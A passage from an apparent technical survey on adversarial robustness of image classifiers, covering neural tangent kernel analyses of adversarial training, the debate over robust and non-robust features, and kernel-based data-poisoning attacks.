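Tsilivis and Kempe infer from the higher concentration that adversarial training makes the kernel depend more on its most robust features, since the top features of infinite-width kernels tend to be the robust ones. But they did not measure how robust this kernel's features are. Moreover, a large eigenvalue makes a feature quick to learn without giving it more influence once training is complete, so the inference is most plausible for a network that stops training before it has fit the eigenvectors with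 smaller eigenvalues.

One exception on MNIST supports a link between concentration and robustness. When the network trained on FGSM examples instead of PGD examples, its kernel's concentration fell below that of standard training. Tsilivis and Kempe attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones.

Because the kernel settles early, they also tested whether the rest of adversarial training is nearly linear. They linearized the CIFAR-10 network after 0, 25 or 50 epochs and continued adversarial training on the linearized version. Training stagnated compared with training the full network, though it did not collapse. The earlier they linearized, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy. So the kernel's later changes may still matter, even if they are small.

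### Can a kernel be more concentrated and have a higher effective rank?

Loo and colleagues measured the kernels of ResNet-18s on 500 training images and found a higher effective rank under adversarial training. This seems to contradict the finding of higher concentration, since one measure suggests that a few eigenvectors dominate and the other that the eigenvalues are more even. But concentration squares the eigenvalues, which makes the small ones almost disappear, while effective rank counts a long tail of small eigenvalues heavily. Two made-up spectra with 500 eigenvalues each show that one kernel can score higher on both:

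| Eigenvalues | Concentration on the top 20 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of size 10 and 480 of size 0.5 | 94% | 225 |
| 40 of size 10 and 460 of size 0 | 50% | 40 |

An adversarial kernel could therefore have both a few dominant features and many weak ones. Nobody has shown that it does, because the two studies also used different networks, perturbation sizes and samples of images. Computing both measures on the same kernels would show whether it does.

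Effective rank is a poor sign of robustness. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Before the first cut, the robust networks had the higher effective rank, as Loo and colleagues had found in runs of 100 epochs. Afterwards, networks trained on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples all had similar effective ranks. A network trained with TE, a variant of adversarial training that avoids the usual late decline in robustness, had the lowest effective rank.

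### When the standard and adversarial kernels diverge

According to Loo and colleagues, adversarial training quickly leads to a different kernel from standard training. When they switched one network from clean to adversarial images at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, but much less than at the start of training. They conclude that the kernel from standard training is closer to the adversarial kernel than to the initial one.

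In Li and colleagues' runs, kernels from different training methods became essentially the same within about ten epochs and barely changed until epoch 100. After the learning rate fell, they changed sharply and became very different from one another. Tsilivis and Kempe could not have seen this later change because they kept the learning rate fixed.

If the early kernels are interchangeable, a network shouldn't need adversarial images early in training. Li and colleagues tested this by training on clean images for the first 100 epochs and on PGD examples for the last 100. This cut training time from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds with little effect on clean or robust accuracy, so standard training can give a robust network a good starting point. But the kernel changes again in the second half, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the kernel from the first half would have been enough.

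### Training new classifiers on frozen kernels

Loo and colleagues answered that question by keeping the kernel fixed. They took kernels from a ResNet-18 before training, after 100 epochs of standard training, and after 100 epochs of adversarial training. For each kernel, they trained centered networks on either clean or adversarial images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. The attack is PGD with $\epsilon = 4/255$, and the uncertainties are spreads over three runs.

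| Frozen kernel | Clean training: clean accuracy | Clean training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 34.11 | 0.00 | 10.46 | 6.27 ± 4.45 |
| After standard training | 85.06 | 41.41 ± 9.75 | 84.85 | 76.15 ± 1.91 |
| After adversarial training | 79.65 | 55.46 ± 1.79 | 81.23 | 57.50 ± 1.56 |

Ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.58% clean accuracy and 51.77% robust accuracy. A classifier fitted on the adversarial kernel had robust accuracy about 4 points higher than that. It was fitted only to clean images, so its robustness can only have come from the kernel.

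A new classifier built from the kernel of an adversarially trained network could be robust even if many of the kernel's features are not. Those features include the original network's own output, so the new classifier could get its robustness by partly reconstructing that network.

The results for the standard kernel suggest that the classifier matters at least as much as the kernel. The kernel is the same in both columns, but adversarial training raises robust accuracy from 41% to 76%, far above the best result on the adversarial kernel. Taken at face value, this means that an ordinary network already has features good enough for a robust classifier but combines them badly.

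Adversarial training on the initial kernel is barely more accurate than guessing, even on clean images. This fits the earlier finding that the robust features of infinite-width kernels were not sufficient for robust classification. A kernel may need to learn from images before it can support robust classification, though those images may not have to be adversarial.

Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for the 76%, but they offer two guesses. The first stage may capture the global structure of the images and leave only local details for adversarial training to fit. Or adversarial training may be more stable when it changes only the weights of a linear model.

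The same pattern appeared with a larger bound, $\epsilon = 8/255$. Clean training on the adversarial kernel gave 49.15% robust accuracy, ordinary adversarial training gave 35.80%, and clean training on the standard kernel gave 32.29%. The frozen kernel's advantage may look larger here because the ordinary network's robustness had peaked and declined by the end of training. On CIFAR-100, with the smaller bound, the figures were 27.35%, 24.42% and 14.16%, in the same order.

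### Does the kernel have to stay frozen?

In another experiment, Loo and colleagues adversarially trained a parent network for 10 epochs, then continued training copies of it on clean images. They kept the kernel frozen in some copies and trained others with ordinary gradient descent (SGD) on the full network, subtracting only the parent's output. They also varied whether the batch normalization statistics stayed frozen.

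| Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Kernel distance from parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent network) | 78.33 | 48.73 | – |
| Centered, statistics frozen | 81.73 | 62.09 | 0 |
| SGD with learning rate 0.0001, statistics frozen | 82.11 | 44.99 | 0.014 |
| SGD with learning rate 0.01, statistics frozen | 82.21 | 44.39 | 0.029 |
| Centered, statistics updated | 30.80 | 19.45 | 0.0012 |

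Loo and colleagues conclude that the full gain in robustness requires a frozen kernel. The SGD models still kept about 90% of their parent's robust accuracy without further training on adversarial images. This is good evidence for inherited robustness, because these models are closer than frozen-kernel models to the ordinary networks PGD was designed to attack.

The 17-point gap between the centered network and the first SGD model is harder to explain, because their kernels are only 0.014 apart. A small change to the kernel might be enough to cause the gap, or PGD might be less effective against centered networks.

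A small kernel distance does not guarantee similar accuracy. In the last row, updating the batch normalization statistics moved the kernel by only 0.0012, yet clean accuracy fell by 51 points. Li and colleagues also found that these statistics matter for robustness. They compared ordinary ResNet-18s with ones trained without running averages, whose batch normalization layers always used the current batch's statistics. The two had similar clean accuracy, but their robust accuracy on the test set was quite different.

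### How an attack can fail on a fragile model

PGD follows the local gradient, which may lead it away from an adversarial example. Suppose the input is a single number, the correct label is +1, and the model's output is $f(x) = 1 - 0.5x + 2x^3$. At $x = 0$ the output decreases as $x$ increases, so PGD increases $x$ and gets stuck near 0.29, where the output is still 0.90. With $\epsilon = 1$, the attacker could have moved to $x = -1$, where the output is −0.5 and the model is wrong. A PGD attack that starts from several random points would probably find this example, but success is less certain when the input has thousands of pixels.

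Centered networks have an additional problem if they use ReLUs, as ResNets do. An ordinary ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, but a centered network's output can jump. In a two-layer network, ignoring the scaling by width, each hidden unit contributes

$$a\,(u \cdot x) \ \text{ if } w_t \cdot x > 0, \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

to the centered output. Here $w_t$ is the unit's frozen weight vector, $u$ is the change in its weights during the second stage, and $a$ is its output weight. When $w_t \cdot x$ crosses zero, the contribution can drop suddenly from a large value to nothing. The gradient gives no warning of this, because it assumes that each unit stays on or off.

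Take $a = 1$, $w_t = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$, and let the rest of the model contribute a constant −0.5. At the input (0.1, 1), the output is 0.5 and the label is +1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, FGSM lowers the second coordinate to 0.8 but doesn't change the first, because the gradient there is zero. The output is then 0.3, so the attack fails. Moving the first coordinate to −0.1 would have switched the unit off and changed the output to −0.5.

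In a wide network each jump is small, but they add up. The infinite-width kernel of the two-layer ReLU network, $(1/2 - \theta/2\pi)\,x \cdot x'$, changes partly because $\theta$ changes, which reflects many units switching on or off. Differentiating a finite centered network in the usual way misses that part entirely. It is unclear how much this affected the ResNet experiments. PGD reduced the centered network with the initial kernel to 0% accuracy, so the attack can work against such models.

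Adversarial training can make the problem worse because it trains a model against one particular attack, as catastrophic overfitting with FGSM shows. The 76% result therefore needs checking more than the others. Adversarial training on the standard kernel raised accuracy under PGD by 35 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could mean the classifier learned to make PGD fail.

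Hein and his co-authors, who built a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, warn that evaluations are often error-prone and lead to overestimates of this kind. They use AutoAttack, which improved on almost all the evaluations in a large-scale study. It would suit centered networks because it includes a black-box attack, which doesn't need gradients and could find a jump by trial and error.

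Re-evaluations of the frozen-kernel models with stronger attacks are hard to find. A simple first check is to increase $\epsilon$ until an attacker could turn every image the same shade of gray. Accuracy should then fall to 10% or below, and if it stays higher, the attack is failing.

### What the top eigenvectors look like

Loo and colleagues also made images of the kernels' leading features. They summed the network's outputs on the training images, weighted by the entries of an eigenvector of the Gram matrix, and took the sum's gradient with respect to the network's parameters. This gradient is a direction in the kernel's feature space. They then adjusted an image until the parameter gradient of the network's output for that image pointed as closely as possible along this direction, or against it.

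The resulting images looked like pure noise for the initial kernel, showed some edges but were mostly uninterpretable for the standard kernel, and clearly resembled particular classes for the adversarial kernel. Earlier work had produced recognizable images by maximizing the class outputs of robust networks. The images here came from the kernel before any new classifier was fitted to it, which suggests that adversarial training changes the features themselves.

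The evidence is limited to four eigenvectors per kernel, computed from 500 training images for the network's dog output. A feature may not be robust even if its image is recognizable. One could test robustness by attacking the individual features of these kernels, as Tsilivis and Kempe did for infinite-width kernels.

Each class output of a network has its own tangent kernel, and kernel specialization measures how much better that kernel matches its class's labels than the other outputs' kernels do. A value of 1 means no better than average. Loo and colleagues found lower specialization under adversarial training, which they interpret as the classes sharing more features. This is compatible with the class-like images if all ten outputs draw on the same class-like features, and the eigenvector images for other outputs did look very similar to those for the dog output.

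Li and colleagues found that specialization depends on the images used to compute the kernel. Values near 1 were associated with greater robustness when the kernel was computed on adversarial images, but not on clean ones.

### Losing robustness when the kernel cannot change

In the kernel regime, adversarial training can't improve the kernel, so any robustness must come from the classifier. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) derives a formula for adversarial training in this regime and finds that the robustness eventually disappears.

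Their adversary increases the squared error on each training image by following the gradient for a fixed time, without a hard limit on the perturbation. This multiplies the error on image $i$ by $e^{g_i s_i(t)}$, where $g_i$ is the squared length of the network's input gradient and $s_i(t)$ is the strength of the attack at training time $t$. Training then corrects the enlarged error, as if time passed faster for that image. With a learning rate of 1, the average prediction of infinitely wide networks is

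$$f_t(x) = K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-K(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\right)Y$$

where $\Xi(t)$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\int_0^t e^{g_i s_i(\tau)}\,d\tau$. Standard training has $t$ in place of every entry.

The two training examples from before have labels +1 and −1 and similarity 0.5. If the attack doubles the effective training time for the first one, the outputs at time 1 are 0.69 and −0.31, compared with 0.39 and −0.39 under standard training. By time 10, both methods fit the labels to within 0.01. In general, if the attacks are small enough, the exponential vanishes as training continues, and adversarial training ends at exactly the same function as standard training. The theorem about exact fitting in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* is a reason to expect that function to be fragile.

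Fu and Wang present this as the main cause of robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy during long adversarial training. But the result depends heavily on their model of the attack. The enlarged error is a multiple of the clean error, so the adversary can't increase the error on an image the network fits exactly, although a real PGD attack can still perturb that image. To keep the perturbations at a fixed size in the model, the attack strength would have to grow without limit as the error shrinks. The adversary in the linearized model also follows the untrained network's input gradients, which don't reflect anything learned in training. And since Li and colleagues found that ResNet kernels change sharply late in training, a theory with a fixed kernel can explain at most part of what happens then.

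The formula also gives a way to make a fixed kernel more robust. In a method called Adv-NTK, Fu and Wang tune the diagonal entries of $\Xi$ to reduce the error on adversarially perturbed validation images. With 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, $\epsilon = 8/255$ and the kernel of a network with three convolutional layers, this raised robust accuracy from 1.31% to 26.79%. Ordinary adversarial training of a finite network with the same architecture reached 12.62%, but this baseline was weak, since some of the finite networks did no better than guessing.

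Adv-NTK changes how far training has progressed on each image without removing any features. Its improvement over plain kernel regression supports the idea that limiting a feature's influence can work better than deleting it. The fixed kernel still performs far worse than the learned ones, though the experiments used different networks and amounts of data.

### Robust kernels and shared features

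These results make it more plausible that adversarial training changes a network's features, but they don't show that two robust networks learn the same ones. A kernel's robustness is a property of one network, and another network could be just as robust while relying on different patterns in the images.

Similar Gram matrices would not establish shared features either. In the first of the two made-up spectra above, the top 20 eigenvectors account for 94% of the squared eigenvalues. Two kernels with that concentration and the same top 20 features would be at most about 0.06 apart, however much the rest differed. The non-robust features that attackers exploit could be among the remaining ones, which barely affect the distance. A Gram matrix of clean images also does not show how the similarities change when someone perturbs an image.

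Two networks could have identical kernels and still be vulnerable to different perturbations. The standard ResNet, the classifier trained on clean images and the classifier trained on adversarial images all had access to the same frozen kernel. Their robust accuracies under PGD were roughly 0%, 41% and 76%, respectively. Even if stronger attacks reduce the last two figures, a feature's presence in the kernel evidently doesn't determine how a network uses it.

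A better way to test whether networks share features would be to fit one network's frozen kernel to another network's outputs on a large set of images. If the resulting model also matched the second network's input gradients on new images, the first network's kernel would contain the features that the second uses. Repeating this with pairs of standard networks and pairs of robust networks would show whether adversarial training makes networks' features more alike.

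## Training networks on perturbed images

If adversarial perturbations contain features that other networks can use, a new network should be able to learn those features from perturbed images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on adversarial images with deliberately wrong labels. The new networks classified ordinary test images far better than guessing, so the perturbations must carry some information about the classes. It is less clear what kind of information this is, and whether networks trained on ordinary images also rely on it.

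### The relabeling experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. Train a standard classifier on the original training set.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training image.
3. Perturb the image within a small bound so that the classifier assigns it to $t$.
4. Replace the image's correct label with $t$.
5. Train a new network on the relabeled images and test it on unmodified images with correct labels.

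The third step is an ordinary attack, except that it lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising it for the correct one:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), t)$$

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. For example, a normal-looking photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat", and only the perturbation connects the image to that label.

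Ilyas and colleagues gave each image a random target in one version of the training set. In the other, the target depended on the original class, so every dog might become a cat and every cat a deer. On CIFAR-10, training on the second version gave 43.7% accuracy on the original test set, where guessing gives 10%. Each perturbation was limited to 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, which is an average change of about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255 if spread evenly over the image.

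This result rules out one simple explanation of adversarial examples, which is that they exploit a pattern that strongly affects the first classifier's output but has nothing to do with the classes in ordinary images. If that were so, the new network would learn to depend on the pattern in the perturbations. Because the pattern wouldn't help on ordinary test images, the new network's accuracy on them would be no better than guessing. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to conclude that standard attacks change features that help to classify unmodified images.

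### Why the fixed targets matter

A small example shows why the two ways of choosing targets test different things. Let each image have two coordinates, $x = (2y, 0.1y)$, where $y$ is the correct label, +1 or −1. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, an attacker can flip the sign of the second coordinate but not the first, so the first is a robust feature and the second is non-robust. If the source classifier gives both coordinates positive weights, an FGSM attack toward target $t$ adds $0.3t$ to each.

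The new classifier is the simplest linear learner, whose weights are the average of each label times its input. We include each image once with each target to imitate random targets without chance fluctuations.

| Targets | New classifier | Output on a clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2$ | $0.63y$ (correct) |
| Always the wrong class | $-1.7x_1 + 0.2x_2$ | $-3.38y$ (wrong) |

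With random targets, the new classifier is correct, but 95% of its output comes from the robust coordinate. The attack could not reverse that coordinate but shifted it slightly toward the target. The classifier could learn from this slight shift because the rest of the image is unrelated to a random target.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this happens with real images. With random targets, robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they had foreseen this problem and that it was one of the main reasons for the version with fixed targets.

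With fixed targets, the robust features predict the wrong class. A dog labeled "cat" still looks like a dog, so a network that relies on visible features will learn to call dogs cats and will fail on the test set. The linear learner in the table fails this way because it gives much more weight to the first coordinate than to the second, which points to the correct class. An accuracy of 43.7% therefore means that the new network often relied on the perturbation even though the visible content pointed to a different answer.

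Robust and non-robust features may not be cleanly separable, though. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that they share underlying patterns and uses this idea to make targeted adversarial examples that transfer well. If so, a perturbation toward "cat" could contain a faint version of patterns that the new network also uses when they are clearly visible.

### How a network can learn from perturbations

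The theory is easiest to follow in the linear case. Let the source be $f(x) = w \cdot x$, and let the attacker move each image a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ toward its target, so that $\delta_i = \epsilon\, t_i\, w/\|w\|$. For the same simple learner, the new prediction at $x$ is

$$f'(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i\,(x_i + \delta_i)\cdot x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i\, x_i \cdot x \;+\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|}\, f(x)$$

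The first term comes from the visible images. With random targets, its average is zero and its typical size falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The second term is the source's prediction multiplied by a positive constant. It doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, because the target appears in both the label and the perturbation, and $t_i^2 = 1$. With enough images, the new model therefore copies the source's classifications, however small the perturbation. If $\epsilon$ is halved, the new model needs about four times as many images.

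A similar calculation works for a wide network early in training, when each training example's coefficient is still roughly proportional to its label. If $u_i$ is the source's input gradient at $x_i$, scaled to length 1, the new network's output is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_i t_i K(x,x_i) \;+\; \epsilon \sum_i u_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} K(x,x_i)$$

The first sum again averages to zero with random targets, and the second does not contain the targets. If the source is also a kernel machine, each $u_i$ is a weighted sum of kernel gradients. For the two-layer ReLU kernel, the gradient of $K(x_i,x_j)$ lies in the plane spanned by the two images, so the perturbation is a mixture of $x_i$ and the source's training images, with positive and negative coefficients. This may be why the perturbation looks like noise to a person even though it contains information about the classes.

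Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a sufficiently wide two-layer network trained on mislabeled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labeled clean examples. Their proof allows any data distribution, whereas their earlier theory required the training examples to be orthogonal to one another, which is unrealistic for images.

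These results make the experiment's success less surprising. In the linear case with random targets, the experiment succeeds whenever the source is accurate and there are enough images, even if the data contain no non-robust features. The version with fixed targets is more informative because its first term does not average to zero, so the perturbations have to outweigh it.

### Does the new network share features or copy them?

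The relabeling experiment doesn't directly show that two networks find the same features independently, because the new network learns from images that the first network helped to make. In the same published discussion, Eric Wallace suggested that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. He showed that networks can also learn from unperturbed images that a model has labeled incorrectly.

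Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new network can't be copying the source's weights, since the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. If "distillation" means that the new network learns the source's features, they say, that is their own hypothesis. They give the example of a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A second model trained on such labels would also learn to associate green with frogs, which would help it recognize real frogs.

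This is a good answer to the claim that the perturbations contain nothing useful. But it doesn't show whether the second model would have relied on green backgrounds if it had trained on correct labels. That is the important question for transfer, because the target of a transferred attack has usually learned from ordinary data.

Ilyas and colleagues found more relevant evidence by comparing architectures. Those that learned best from the relabeled images were also the easiest to fool with transferred attacks. An architecture that tends to pick up the features in the perturbations should also learn to use them when it trains on ordinary images, which would make it vulnerable when an attacker changes them.

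Another possible explanation is that some architectures might be more sensitive to faint patterns of every kind, which would make them both quick to learn from perturbations and easy to fool. Repeating the comparison with each architecture as the source could test this. The same architectures should rank highest every time if general sensitivity is responsible, whereas the order should depend on the source if shared features are.

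### Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach

A network can also have adversarial examples that other networks learn nothing useful from. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but not ten others with different random initializations. If $f$ is the network under attack and $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ are the others, the attack minimizes

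$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'), t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathcal{L}(f_i(x'), y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ toward the wrong class $t$, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class $y$.

Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the relabeling experiment, always using the next class as the target. The bounds were $8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 2.5 in the Euclidean norm, five times the Euclidean bound above. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if the network predicts the target class. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabeled images classified unmodified test images correctly and how often it assigned them to the next class. All figures are percentages.

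| Attack | Success on source | Success on new network | Correct label | Next class's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, Euclidean | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new perturbations fooled their source network almost every time but fooled a new network only 0.8% of the time. That is close to the rate we would expect with no attack, since a network with 95% accuracy assigns an average of about 0.6% of images to each wrong class. Networks trained on these images mostly learned to give each kind of object the next class's label, which is what a person would learn from them.

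The attack forces the perturbations to fail on the ten networks in the formula. They also failed on an eleventh network that was not in the formula, which suggests that independently trained networks have a good deal in common, and that removing the common part leaves something specific to the source.

However, the perturbations probably still contain some features. The second term of the loss rewards the attacker for making the other networks more confident in the correct class, which may add features of that class to the image. A perturbed dog labeled "cat" would then contain extra evidence for "dog". This could explain why training on these images teaches the shifted labels so much better than training on PGD images does. Nakkiran mentions another version that instead subtracts the other networks' gradients toward the target class. It worked well for small perturbations and might give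 a purer example of a bug.

The PGD results also complicate Engstrom and colleagues' reply that, in their own fixed-target experiment, networks learned the association with non-robust features better than the one with robust features. In Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ experiment, the networks gave the next class's label much more often than the correct one, so the visible features had more influence. The features a network prefers evidently depend on the attack and its size.

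The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Engstrom and colleagues claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a model's bugs would not be enough to make it robust. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their comparison of architectures, since the perturbations don't transfer between networks and training on them doesn't help a network classify ordinary images.

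Nakkiran's attack is designed to avoid the gradient direction that networks have in common. Averaging the gradients of many wide networks gives approximately the gradient of the infinite-width kernel machine, which is the direction a kernel attack follows. In the kernel regime, the gradient of a very wide network with its initial output subtracted lies almost entirely along this common direction, so perturbations that fool only that network should be difficult to find.

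### Vulnerability without non-robust features

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which adversarial examples result from overfitting. Every image is almost solid black or solid white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel. One image in ten has the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fit 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image.

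The wrong labels largely explain the network's vulnerability. Two white training images differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel. If one is labeled "white" and the other "black", a network that fits both must change its answer somewhere on the straight line between them. That point is within 0.1 of at least one of the two images in every pixel. The network must therefore be vulnerable near some of its training images, though this argument doesn't explain why changes ten times smaller were enough to fool it. When training stopped after one epoch, before the network had fit the wrong labels, the network was robust.

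Engstrom and colleagues accept this example and note that standard networks remain robust on the same data without label noise or overfitting. The data therefore still matter, but the vulnerability here comes from errors in the labels, not from a useful pattern in the images. Nakkiran doesn't report whether these adversarial examples transfer. If two networks fit the same mislabeled images, they might become vulnerable in similar places, and attacks could transfer between them without any shared non-robust feature.

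This example depends on what counts as a feature. Nakkiran considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real images. The counterpart can be made by changing the feature's values only at points that are near real images but are not real images themselves. Under this definition, every dataset therefore has useful, non-robust features, even the dataset of black and white squares.

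### Two kinds of useful, non-robust feature

Goh found a related problem with the definition by studying linear features. If $f(x) = a \cdot x / s$, where $s$ scales the feature to variance one, its correlation with the label under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{s}$$

where $\|a\|_*$ is the largest change in $a \cdot x$ that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Goh first looked at the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. The less robust directions also tended to be less useful, and none stood out as both useful and non-robust. But combining directions can produce such features in two ways.

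The first way is to add up many weak features. Suppose an image has 400 pixels, each with the value $0.1y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 54% of the time, but the sign of the average over all pixels matches it about 98% of the time. An attacker with $\epsilon = 0.2$ can lower the average's accuracy to about 2% by moving every pixel by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, since the average contains real information about the label, spread thinly over many pixels.

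The second way is to mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, non-robust one. Let $x_1 = y$, and let $x_2$ be noise that is independent of the label and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The feature $(x_1 + 10x_2)/\sqrt 2$ has variance one and a correlation of 0.71 with the label. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an attacker can reduce the correlation to −0.07. This feature meets the definition of useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from $x_1$ and almost all of its fragility comes from $x_2$.

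An adversarial example that exploits the mixed feature wouldn't reveal any hidden information in the data. Two models could also share $x_1$ but mix in different noise, in which case perturbations that rely on the noise wouldn't transfer between them.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows for both kinds, but argue that their experiment with fixed targets distinguishes them. In the mixed case, the attack reverses only the useless part. The robust part still shows the original class, so the new network associates it with the wrong label and fails on the test set. Since the networks in the experiment did not fail, the perturbations they trained on must contain something closer to the first kind. Goh finds it surprising that the experiment can distinguish the two kinds when the definition can't, and considers finding a definition that can an open problem.

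### Are the features useful outside supervised learning?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* argues that a real feature should be useful for more than one way of learning. For comparison, it cites backdoor attacks, in which adding a meaningless pattern to images is enough to make a network choose a given class.

To test this, the study used images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features of a supervised network. It trained new networks on these images with supervised learning and with three methods that don't use labels. The contrastive method SimCLR learns to recognize altered versions of the same image, the masked autoencoder MAE fills in missing parts, and the diffusion model DDPM removes added noise. The study then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy from training on natural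 images.

| Dataset and method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The non-robust features lost most of their usefulness when the training method changed, while the robust ones kept theirs. Adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained with different methods. The study concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

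The transfer result suggests that networks need similar training objectives to share non-robust features, or at least that similar objectives make sharing much more likely. If networks used these features simply because images contain them, we might expect networks to use them whatever the training method.

The usefulness result is weaker evidence against the features being real. A model that fills in missing parts of an image or removes noise gains little from learning a very faint pattern, even if the pattern predicts the class perfectly. Contrastive training may discard such a pattern because altering the images destroys it. The test also favors robust features because they are large and visible, which gives a method without labels more reason to learn them.

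The comparison with backdoors is also imperfect. A backdoor pattern is correlated with the class only because an attacker added it to the data. The networks in the relabeling experiment did well on unaltered test images, so at least some of what they learned was already in natural images. Whether to call it a feature or a shortcut depends on whether a feature has to be useful for other tasks.

### Can a dataset make a network robust?

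The companion experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They started with an adversarially trained network, whose penultimate layer gives a vector of activations $g(x)$ for each image. For each training image $x$, they took another image $x_r$, chosen without regard to the class of $x$, and changed it by gradient descent to minimize

$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

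The resulting image gets the label of $x$. The features the robust network uses have nearly the same values as in $x$, so they still predict the label. Other features come mostly from the unrelated starting image, so they should be useless for predicting the label, assuming the optimization doesn't change them as a side effect.

A new network trained in the standard way on these images was accurate on clean test images and had some robust accuracy. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made a second dataset from the activations of a standard network. A network trained on this dataset had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to make the data.

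The experiment therefore shows that standard training does not always produce fragile networks. But making the dataset required an adversarially trained network, and the new network's robustness may come from that one, much as the networks in the relabeling experiment learned their source's features. The robustness may also be smaller than it first seemed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that supervised networks trained on such data have only limited robustness under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ bound, and that networks trained on it without labels are largely non-robust.

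Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, used the tangent kernel to optimize a robust dataset directly. The task is to choose a set of images $S$ with labels $Y_S$ so that a kernel machine trained on them does well on perturbed images:

$$\min_S \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\left(K(X+\delta, S)\,K(S,S)^{-1}\,Y_S,\; Y\right)$$

In principle, an ordinary network trained on $S$ would then be robust without adversarial training. But Tsilivis, Su and Kempe point out shortcomings of their method. After re-examining the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, they conclude that getting robustness from data alone is harder than people had thought.

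The difficulty may be partly that the optimization makes a kernel machine robust, while a practical network that leaves the kernel regime can learn a different function from the same images. Robustness is hard to transfer this way because an attacker may need only one direction in which the network differs from the kernel machine.

### Using the kernel to spoil training data

Using the kernel to make a dataset worse is easier. Nakkiran points out that the relabeling experiment already implies such an attack. If perturbed images teach a network to associate the perturbation with the label, an attacker can perturb every image toward another class and leave the labels correct. Based on the original experiment's numbers, a network trained on this data would misclassify test images in a fixed pattern, such as calling cats birds, 43.7% of the time.

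The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack, which Yuan and Wu introduced in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2021), searches directly for the small changes to the training images that will most reduce a trained network's accuracy on a separate set of clean images. For an ordinary network this is a very expensive search, because the effect of each change is known only after training, and computing how to improve the change means differentiating through the whole training process. The kernel's closed-form solution replaces training with a formula:

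$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\left(K(X_V, X_\delta)\,K(X_\delta,X_\delta)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta K(X_\delta,X_\delta)\,t}\right)Y,\; Y_V\right), \qquad X_\delta = X + \delta$$

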